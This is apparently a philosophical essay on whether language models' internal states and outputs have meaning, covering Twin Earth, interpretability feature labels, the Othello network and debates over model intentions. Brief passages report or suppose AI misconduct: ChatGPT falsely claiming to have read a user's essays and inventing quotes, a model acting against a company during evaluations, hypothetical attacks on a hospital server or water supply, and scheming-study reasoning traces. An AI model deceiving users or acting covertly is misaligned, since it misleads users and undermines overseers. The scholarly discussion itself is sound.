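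A critic can deny that the first man ever believed he had arthritis in his thigh. Perhaps he was mistaken only about the word "arthritis" and correctly believed that something like his old disease had spread. Burge answers that the man accepts the doctor's correction and goes on to ask what is wrong with his thigh. If he had been using a private concept, he would have had no reason to accept the correction.

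Daniel Dennett describes a vending machine built in the United States to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state that Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and these are cases of error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where people use it to accept quarter-balboa coins, which also produce Q. Now Q means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and it is an error when a US quarter produces Q. The circuitry is the same, but what counts as an error has changed because people are using the machine for a different job.

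Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor think this shows little about minds. They hold that the machine's states have only the meaning people give them, while human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replies that natural selection designed people much as engineers designed the machine, so human thoughts get their meaning from outside too. Even a critic who rejects that reply accepts the externalist's conclusion for vending machines, that the meaning of their states comes from outside them. To deny the same of a language model, the critic would have to explain why it is more like a person than like a vending machine.

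In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, different only in its past. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise his friends, since it had never met them, or mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them. Many people find this hard to accept. A critic can say that Swampman answers questions and finds its way home, so any theory that denies it thoughts must be wrong.

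The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a compromise. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content when it first appears, but thinks they acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable ways of succeeding. If Shea is right, the internal facts are not enough to fix content at first, but a history of learning can later help fix it, as evolution does for animals.

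### The same weights on two planets

Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model on text written before 1750, and the text is word for word the same on both planets. (Modern text would differ, because the chemistry books would give different formulas.) Both models start from the same random weights and process the text in the same order on identical computers, so they end up with identical weights. Each model has a feature that becomes active when a passage is about water. The models are internally identical, but whether the two features represent the same thing depends on which theory of content is correct.

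| Theory | What fixes a state's content | Verdict on the two features |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | What the state correlates with under the relevant conditions | Different, if those conditions are each planet's own |
| Causal | What normally causes the state | Different if the relevant cause is the liquid, the same if it is the word |
| Teleosemantic | What evolution, learning or design gave the state the job of tracking | Depends on what training selected the feature for |
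| Structural | What has the same pattern of relations as the system's states | The same |
| Inferential role | How the state interacts with other states in reasoning | The same, if only internal steps count |

**Information.** Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire more likely. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adopts. For an internal state R and a condition Z,

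I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R.

Suppose half the passages on Earth are about water, and the feature is active for exactly those. Someone who doesn't know whether the feature is active for a passage has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether its writer was discussing H2O. Learning whether the feature is active removes all of that uncertainty, so the feature carries 1 bit of information about H2O. On Twin Earth nobody has ever discussed H2O, so there is no uncertainty to remove, and the feature carries no information about H2O and 1 bit about XYZ. The two features therefore differ in content.

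If equal numbers of passages from the two planets are mixed, a quarter of them are about H2O, so the uncertainty about whether a passage is about H2O is roughly 0.81 bits. No uncertainty remains when the feature is inactive, and 1 bit remains when it is active, because the chances are then even. The feature is active for half the passages, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the feature carries about 0.31 bits about H2O. It carries the same amount about XYZ, and a full bit about whether the passage is about either liquid. By this measure, both features represent "H2O or XYZ". The weights don't determine whether to measure the two planets' passages together or separately.

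Even on one planet, a single state correlates with many things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a brighter patch next to a darker one. Its response correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to choose among them. The "water" feature likewise correlates with both the liquid and the word.

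Causal theories hold that a state's content depends on what caused it. Text-only models have never been in contact with water, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a causal chain still connects them to the world. Cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the model's states. The same kind of chain for the word "water" leads back to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

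But the causal chain leading to an internal state has many links, and a causal theory has to say which of them the state is about. It also has to allow for error. If a horse in bad light sets off the state that dogs normally set off, the state should still represent dogs, not "dogs or horses in bad light". Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution was that the state represents the cause on which the others depend. Painted mules can make someone think of zebras only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still do so if there were no painted mules.

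Fodor's test seems to imply that the feature in a text-only model represents the word "water" rather than the liquid. The liquid affects the feature only through the word and the words around it, so breaking the link between word and feature would also break the link between liquid and feature. The word, however, would still activate the feature even if everyone had always used it for something else. If so, the features on both planets represent the word and have the same content. The result would be less clear for a model that also takes in pictures, because the same thing can then reach a feature by more than one route. The text and photographs that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature have the bridge in common, which is some reason to think that this feature is about more than a word.

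**Function.** Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, answer the disjunction problem by appealing to function. A state represents what it has the job of tracking, and it can fail at that job. In Fred Dretske's related theory, the job is to carry certain information. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states survived because toads that had them caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training can give a network's states functions too. They don't think it is a problem that training changes weights in a chosen direction while genetic mutations are random, because both processes can give a state something to succeed or fail at.

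Philosophers still disagree about whether a toad's state represents flies or small, dark, moving objects, and the "water" feature raises the same difficulty. Training rewarded the model for predicting words. One could say that the feature's job is to help with that, in which case the features on the two planets have the same job and content. Goldstein and Levinstein would add that tracking the world may be a good way to predict words. A model can continue a passage about a leaking boat more easily if it keeps track of where the water is. If training kept the feature for that reason, the feature's job was to track the liquid in the boat, which differs between the planets. But H2O and XYZ leak, boil and drown people in exactly the same way, so a defender of shared content could say that training selected the feature for tracking any liquid that behaves like that.

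Function also matters for a network with no training history. Suppose a faulty program fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the Earth model's weights. On Millikan's theory, the resulting network represents nothing. Shea's theory would allow its states to acquire content through feedback, but the weights of most deployed models don't change while people use them. The network would need some other stabilising history, perhaps one in which users keep running it because its answers are useful.

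**Structure.** A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Structural theories look for a similar match between a system's states and the world. There is good evidence that language models have such structure. In a 2022 experiment discussed by Yetman and by Goldstein and Levinstein, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. Patel and Pavlick then systematically rotated the pairing of codes and names, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they assigned the names at random.

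Patel and Pavlick's result suggests that the model had learned how colours relate to one another. But the same structure fitted the real pairing and the rotated one equally well, so the model had to learn which pairing to use from the sixty examples. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties can share a structure, and that structure alone would leave open which of them a state refers to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued more generally that any collection with enough members has relations that match a given structure, unless something limits which relations count.

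This is a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that models with different designs and training data come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence is that as models get larger and better, they agree more about which inputs are similar to each other. Landau and Keren reply that this agreement shows what the models share, but not what their states are about. The two "water" models agree perfectly about how similar any two inputs are, yet on several theories their features refer to different liquids. Landau and Keren also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that the chance of accidental agreement grows with the size of the models. When the team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some agreement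 about local structure remained.

**Role in reasoning.** On an inferential-role theory, a state represents water because of the conclusions the system draws from it, such as that the ground will be wet. The two models draw the same conclusions from the same inputs, so on this theory their features have the same content. A defender of the theory can say the contents differ by counting the system's interactions with its surroundings as part of the role, but those are external facts. Chalmers notes that theories based on use handle abstract concepts such as addition better than theories based on information do, but often leave a state's content indeterminate. Many philosophers therefore combine the two kinds of theory.

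### How features get their labels

Interpretability researchers rely on the same two ideas, usually without committing themselves to a theory. Chalmers points out that labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it matches the principle that content depends on information, and testing the label by intervention matches the principle that content depends on use.

Templeton and colleagues, who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024, took both steps. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. When the team raised the bridge feature's activation to ten times its original value, the model produced text about the bridge where it otherwise would not have, including statements that it was the bridge. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though the team relied on Claude itself for much of the interpreting.

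A label of this kind depends on external facts. Somebody has to know that the photographs show the Golden Gate Bridge and that the text is in English. The dictionary that matches each number the model receives to a word or part of a word is also outside the model. An investigator with the weights but no dictionary could find a feature, trace its causes inside the network and predict its effects without knowing that it has anything to do with water.

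With the dictionary, she can label the feature "water". Her counterpart on Twin Earth, looking at the same numbers, would write the same word but mean XYZ by it. Both labels may be correct. They differ in meaning because each researcher's word refers to the liquid on their own planet, not because of anything measured in the networks.

Labels can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. Templeton and colleagues found a "sycophancy" feature, which is active when the model flatters someone. Chalmers observes that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the feature may indicate how the model is behaving rather than what it is representing. Levinstein and Herrmann objected to lie detection on similar grounds. They trained probes on six sets of true and false statements. The probes worked well on these, so "true" seemed a reasonable label for what they detected. But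 when the same statements were tested with a "not" added, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

### Conditions for representing something

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. They must carry information about it, the rest of the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps Harding's condition about information, makes the one about use more precise and drops the one about misrepresentation. On his account, an internal state represents something if:

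1. The state carries information about it.
2. The system is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to that thing.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Robustly" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient for representation but doesn't claim that they are necessary. States that merely correlate with something don't meet them. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

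Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, because he doubts that accuracy explains success. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and one who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other road. These examples show that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is accurate. But the second map still misrepresents the other roads, so the examples give no reason to think that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

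The possibility of error also helps with the question of what a state is about, which Yetman deliberately leaves open. The "water" feature meets his four conditions for the word "water". It arguably meets them for the liquid too, since nearly everything a text-only model does in connection with the liquid consists of producing words about it. Suppose the feature becomes active when the model processes a newspaper report that a man drank a glass of water, but the glass contained gin. The feature is accurate if it represents the word and wrong if it represents what was in the glass. Anyone who applies Harding's third condition has to decide which it represents.

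Baker and colleagues make a related point. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach left for a cup on the right. Their visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, because a fixed reversal destroys none of it. To say that the system misrepresents the position, one has to look at how the person uses its internal state, and to say that the person reached the wrong way, one has to know where the cup was.

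### The Othello network

The network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 is the most discussed case of an internal state that seems to represent something. The network saw only lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules, and almost always continued them with a legal move. Memory doesn't explain this, because when Li's team retrained the network without a quarter of the possible courses of play, 99.98% of its moves were still legal in tests on the full range. Probes that read the state of each square from the network's activations had an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a clever enough probe might have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it, so the interventions were needed as well.

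Li's team had trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead used the labels "mine" for tiles belonging to the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's tiles, and "empty". With these labels, a linear probe was enough. They could also change a tile from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

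A tile is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "yours" and white is about to move. Its colour therefore depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, which is XOR with its output reversed. No weighted sum of the two facts can give that answer, so a linear probe can't compute the colour from them, even though together they determine it. The network doesn't need the colour, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

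People naturally describe an Othello board in terms of black and white, but researchers who looked inside the network found good reason to prefer another description. Internal facts can therefore give us reason to revise the labels we bring to a network, as well as to confirm them.

The network's internals still don't determine which squares its states are about. An Othello game begins with four tiles in the centre, and reflecting the board across the diagonal from a1 to h8 leaves both the starting position and the rules unchanged. Suppose "F5" stood for the square that players call e6, "E6" stood for f5, and so on for every other square. Every legal game would still be legal, and the network's predictions would be just as good. One reading is right only because players follow a convention for lettering and numbering the board.

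A critic could say that an Othello square is only a position in the structure of the game, so both readings describe the same thing. That is plausible for a board game, where the location of the squares hardly matters. It is much less plausible for Llama-2, another language model. In a study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the locations of real cities from its activations. A visitor following a map that swapped two cities would end up in the wrong one.

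Later work has also complicated the claim that the network depends on a model of the board. Yetman reports that late in a game the network often settles on a move before it has computed the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then and it doesn't need the board state. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues introduced stricter tests for games, navigation and logic puzzles. One test was based on the idea that if two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, models that did well on existing tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. These results concern how well the networks keep track of a situation, so even if a network passed every test, the players would still decide how the board is lettered.

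### Adding the environment, or doing without it

Chalmers considers externalism as an objection to interpreting AI systems in terms of their beliefs and goals, and offers three replies. An interpreter can use facts about the environment along with the internal facts. She can settle for narrow content, which depends on internal facts alone. Or she can use environmental facts where she has them and fairly narrow descriptions where she doesn't.

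The first reply is sensible advice, but it concedes that internal facts are not enough. Chalmers mentions two difficulties with it, that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment and that some of the relevant facts may be unknown. In 1750, nobody could have said in chemical terms which liquid either "water" feature was about, however well they understood the network.

An interpreter also has to decide whether a state's reference depends on the environment in which the system learned or the one in which it now works. If someone moves the Earth model to Twin Earth, it will have learned its "water" feature around H2O but will now use it around XYZ, much like the vending machine sent to Panama. The same question arises for models trained in practice environments and deployed elsewhere. Suppose a model has trained only on sealed networks, and an internal state marks the machine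 it is supposed to break into. On a live network, the same state becomes active for a hospital's server. The model has made an error if the state represents "target in an exercise", but not if it represents "machine to break into". A theory based on training history favours the first interpretation, although every target in training fitted both descriptions.

Narrow content seems to avoid these problems. Chalmers suggests that replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" usually loses little explanatory power. Some philosophers make this precise by treating narrow content as a function from environments to referents. The "water" features on the two planets then share one function, which gives H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. A swamp network would have the same function as its trained duplicate, because the function doesn't depend on history.

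It is harder to identify this function from the weights alone. English speakers help determine what "clear", "liquid" and "around here" mean, as the people around Burge's patient did for "arthritis". And if the network's boundary is where the numbers enter, the same numbers could encode a different language about a different subject in another environment. A defender can answer that the patterns in billions of sentences are so intricate that hardly any other subject would fit them. That may well be true, and it would make decipherment possible, but the decipherer would need to compare the patterns with what she already knew about rivers, rain and thirst.

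In practice, interpreters share a world with the systems they study and can easily fill in such descriptions, so narrow content is enough for many safety purposes, especially those that concern what a model will do next. If a model plans to contaminate a city's drinking supply, an auditor can stop it without knowing whether the supply is H2O or XYZ. If an internal state represents a door as locked while the model writes that it is open, the discrepancy is worth investigating, whichever door it is. Narrow content also makes testing easier because copies of a model with the same internal states share it. What researchers learn from a copy in a sealed laboratory therefore applies to a copy in use, as long as both receive the same inputs.

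Narrow content is less useful when safety depends on a particular person or thing. To check whether a model's picture of its situation is accurate, an auditor has to compare it with the actual situation. The heating controller's narrow content can be correct while the room is freezing, if its input comes from a humidity sensor. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company during Anthropic's evaluations, a record of its narrow contents might have included "the company that my instructions name". An auditor would have had to look up who owned the server to find out whom to warn.

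## What the words a model produces mean

Philosophers disagree about whether English words keep their usual meanings when a model produces them. If they do, the model's output may not need the kind of interpretation that researchers make when they give an internal feature a label such as "water".

In 1957, Paul Grice gave the standard account of speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance. He set aside the sense in which smoke means fire, since that doesn't require anyone to intend anything. In his view, a person who means something by an utterance intends to affect what her audience thinks by getting them to recognise that intention. Suppose a host wants his guests to believe it is late. If he says "It's late", he relies on them to see what he is trying to get across. If he secretly puts the clock forward instead, he hasn't told them anything, because his plan depends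 on their not noticing it.

Sentence meaning is what the words mean in their language, which can differ from what the speaker means by them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who sends a nurse a text message he wrote for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". The nurse gives a patient a test at four o'clock and can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, although he didn't mean to tell her to give a test.

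A printed sentence can be true or false even if whatever printed it means nothing by it. When a station display shows "The 14:10 is running late", passengers can look at the platform and find that the sentence is false. Philosophers usually trace the meaning of such text to the designers, who connected the words to data about trains. Stone and Stojnić point out that this explanation doesn't work for chatbots. When a chatbot writes "those pieces", no designer has chosen the phrase or decided what it refers to.

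### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has certain intentions.
2. Large language models do not have these intentions.
3. Therefore the outputs of large language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners have every reason to take "bat" in the sense that makes her sentence true. They conclude that her intention helped determine what the word meant. Similarly,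 "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general.

They then extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the same ones could belong to infinitely many possible languages. To use a particular language, a speaker needs beliefs about what its words mean and an intention to express something with them. These attitudes can be implicit. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

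On this view, people who read a chatbot's answer pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning these readers find "ersatz" but accept that the pretence is useful. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that bats can, ends up with a true belief.

### What the internal facts show about the second premise

Much of the case for the second premise concerns what happens inside a model, so it can be checked against the internal facts. One part is weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector that the model starts from. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer then repeatedly adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it, so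 "bank" ends up with different numbers in a passage about rivers than in one about money. Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that language models distinguish fine shades of word meaning in this way.

If a model writes "bat" because of an internal state that distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment, that state does much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They would object that the state is not a concept of an animal, because the model has learned only from text. Whether they are right depends on which theory of content is correct, which the model's vectors don't show.

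They also object that a model receives text in fragments, called tokens, which often don't correspond to words. Stone and Stojnić point out that human listeners have a similar problem. The sounds of "I want a racket" could also be "I want to rack it", and a listener has to work out where the words begin. Another objection is that software picks each token partly at random, from candidates that may lead to quite different claims. But engineers can turn the randomness off, and it would be strange if doing so made the same sentence meaningful.

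Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining argument is stronger. Developers train language models to predict tokens, and the same type of network can learn to process brain scans or sequences of amino acids. They argue that nothing in the vectors a network processes indicates which kind of data they represent, so if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. A critic can answer that predicting a conversation well may require keeping track of its subject, such as the water in the leaking boat. Whether that would amount to an intention to communicate depends on what intentions are.

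### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise, for people as well as machines. Their best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because what she said is false. She used the word "rats" without intending to, and it still had its ordinary meaning.

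Stone and Stojnić hold that the process that produced a word makes it the word it is. When people speak, they activate entries in a mental dictionary, and the most active entry shapes the sounds that follow. Sometimes a related entry is the most active, and the speaker says "rats" instead of "cats". An entry counts as a particular word because a chain of speakers connects it to the occasion when somebody coined that word. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means noise are different words with the same spelling, because the first goes back through French to Arabic and the second comes from a Middle English imitation of the sound. Stone and Stojnić argue that a trained network also selects items that it has acquired from people's words. If the wind blows sand into the shape of "racket", nothing has been selected and there is no such history.

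This account also explains Sita's case without mentioning her intentions. "Bat" meant the animal because she selected the word for the animal. The two accounts disagree about the quiz. If literal meaning requires an intention to use that word, "rats" meant either cats, in which case the contestant should keep her point, or nothing, in which case she said nothing false. A defender could reply that she still had a general intention to speak English. That would save the premise, but it would then require much less of a speaker.

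Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain, because no dictionary lists the person that "she" refers to, but they argue that rules of language settle this too. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence and obviously the person the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić say that when two clauses are parallel, an unstressed pronoun in the object's place refers to the earlier object, whatever the speaker intends. The example is persuasive, but other sentences are more ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", in which either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. Stone and Stojnić would have to find a difference in linguistic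 structure behind each of these readings.

On their view, internal facts matter because selecting a word is an internal event. But the chain of speakers and the conventions of English lie outside the network. If a chance duplicate of a trained network made the same selections, on this account it would not be producing English, because it would have no connection to anyone's words.

### Borrowing a name from a community

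*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) also relies on the history of words. It compares ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same words. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. Yet his message makes a false claim about Peano, because he picked up the name in a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' trail has no connection with that community.

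A model trained on the sentence that Luke read is in much the same position as Luke, provided that it belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, though they find the obvious reasons for excluding models unconvincing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not referring to the emperor, so borrowing a name seems to require an intention to use it as others do. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name with the same spelling, which a model does not do when it continues a passage about Napoleon's battles.

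Common names cause another difficulty. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name in a system's output refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are named Muhammad. If most of the training data about the name came from a famous boxer, a model that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A theory of borrowed reference can avoid this by giving more weight to recent links, since the customer's name reached the model from the customer or the bank. But the theory then needs a rule for which links count, and that rule will again involve facts outside the model.

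Grindrod thinks people often test models against theories of mental content when they should use theories of linguistic content. A theory of mental content has to explain how thoughts can be about anything, while a theory of linguistic content can assume that a language already exists and that its users depend on it. A model might therefore fail the tests for having thoughts of its own and still use words meaningfully. One theory Grindrod applies to models is Gareth Evans's account of names. In this account, "producers" know the bearer of a name and keep the name attached to that person, while other people just use it. On this account, a model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a producer.

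Another reply does not depend on reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning comes from how concepts relate to one another, and that a model's internal states approximate these relations. This would make the meaning of a model's words depend much more on internal facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the idea on the word "and". Someone who understands it can infer "A and B" from the claims A and B, and can infer each claim from "A and B". A logic gate that computes AND has the same structure, but it need not represent anything. The pattern gives the meaning of "and" only if A and B are claims that can be true or false. This is a good objection to relying on structure alone, but it doesn't show that a model's sentences make no claims. To show that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their original argument.

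### Text that inherits its meaning

A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare means what the original means. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this derivative meaning. They ask whether a model's text could have it even when the model writes a sentence nobody has written before.

They begin with two simpler machines. The first copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the order of the words is an accident. The second takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the names in it, producing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The machine reliably preserves the grammar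 of the original, and with it the way the words combine into a statement.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the property language models pass on from their training text is intelligibility. Models trained on text people can understand mostly produce text people can understand, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. False sentences can be intelligible too, so a model's factual errors aren't evidence against this account.

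Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment that works like the duplication argument. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

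Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the weights would be the same for English and English*. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English* page, and they accept that photocopies usually have meaning, because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the page it copies. A machine can therefore preserve meaning without knowing anything about it, so the thought experiment doesn't rule out that a model's text inherits its meaning. It does show that nobody could tell from the weights whether the text had inherited its meaning from English or from English*.

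### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training data if nobody in that data had used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names the things in it, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

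Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of other people, such as the developers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader, and find problems with each. The developers might have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are, and a program that strings words together at random might have produced the prompt. The reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader's understanding can't be enough by itself. If a frog croaked only on nights before rain, and its croak happened to sound like "rain", people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count invented names as some evidence that models have intentions of their own.

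Stone and Stojnić see no need for this conclusion. Suppose a person writes the same description but mixes up the history and is thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary. They argue that the text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits him. If so, the description determines what the name refers to, whether a person or a model wrote it.

This seems right when a name comes with a list of accurate facts, but it is less clear what to say when the facts fit nobody, or fit two people equally well. We would ask a human writer whom she had in mind. For a model, an investigator could look for a feature that usually responds to Robespierre and check whether it was active as the model wrote "Marion Starlight". That would be good evidence of where the description came from. But the person who was thinking of Barras still wrote about Robespierre, so even a perfect record of what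 was active inside a writer may not show whom the text is about.

### Meaning as use

Wittgenstein looked for meaning in what people do with words. Early in the *Investigations* he imagines a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who has learned to bring a slab in response. If the assistant brought a beam, the builder could point to the slabs and call again. The word's role in this routine of training, calling, fetching and correcting shows what it means.

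A transcript of the builder's calls would record the words but not the stones. A network trained on many transcripts could learn to predict the next call very accurately without fetching anything. Some researchers have linked Wittgenstein's idea with the approach behind language models, which represents a word's meaning by where the word occurs in text. Grindrod doubts the connection because Wittgenstein's "use" includes what people do as well as what they say, and a collection of texts gives only a limited picture of that use.

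This suggests that a model only reproduces the traces of a practice. A conversation that Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, supports this view. Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It called the first one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her essays, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had not written. Later it apologised, but still falsely implied that it had read some of the essays. A person who says she has read something is expected to have looked at it, and a person who takes back a false claim is expected to stop making it. ChatGPT produced the words of an apology without changing its behaviour as an apology requires.

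The opposite answer is that models now take part in many activities outside the text. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled his children in one. The names in its answer worked as camp names normally do. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which is something like correction. And an agent can delete a file by writing a command, which is closer to fetching a slab than to talking about one. On this view, ChatGPT used "read" badly in 2025 because it lacked reliable access to the essays, and a system that opened and examined them would use the word in a more ordinary way.

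Stone and Stojnić's own position doesn't depend on either answer. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves because they accord with the rules, even though the program doesn't intentionally follow them. Klein could find the camp because he and the people who ran it shared a language. The camp's name referred to the same place whether or not GPT-5 belonged to their language community. But GPT-5's membership would affect whether it recommended the camp, in the sense that a friend does, or only produced a sentence that Klein could use as a recommendation.

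### One sentence in three contexts

Suppose a model outputs "The bridge is closed" in three conversations. A driver has asked whether she can cross the river. A tourist has sent a photograph of a French sign and asked what it says in English. Someone playing a fantasy game has asked the model to speak as a guard.

The sentence has the same meaning in English each time, but different things would make it wrong. The answer to the driver is wrong if the bridge is open. The answer to the tourist is wrong if the sign says something else, but it is still a good translation if the sign is out of date and the bridge is open. The guard's line in the game isn't about a real bridge, but it could contradict something earlier in the story. The context shows which bridge the words are about, if any, and whether the reader may rely on them as information about it.

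Most of this context is in the conversation, so it is inside the model when it answers, and researchers might well find different activations in the three cases. But the conversation doesn't always contain it. Suppose two people send a model the same question, "Is the Mill Lane bridge closed?" One is about to drive there, and the other is writing a play and wants a line for a bored official. If the software also uses the same random numbers, the model goes through the same states and gives the same answer. A false answer would misinform the driver, but the playwright could use it as well as a true one.

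Nothing in the question suggested fiction, so it is reasonable to say that the model made the same assertion to both people and that only one of them cared whether it was true. But this description relies on people normally treating a chatbot's answer to a plain question as information. If everybody used the system only to write plays, the same output would be a line of dialogue by default.

### Unusual words in reasoning traces

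The words discussed so far have familiar uses that a reader can start from. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could make models less likely to act covertly. They examined reasoning traces, the text that models generate before they answer. In the traces of OpenAI's o3 model, ordinary words such as "watchers", "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" appeared where their usual meanings made little sense.

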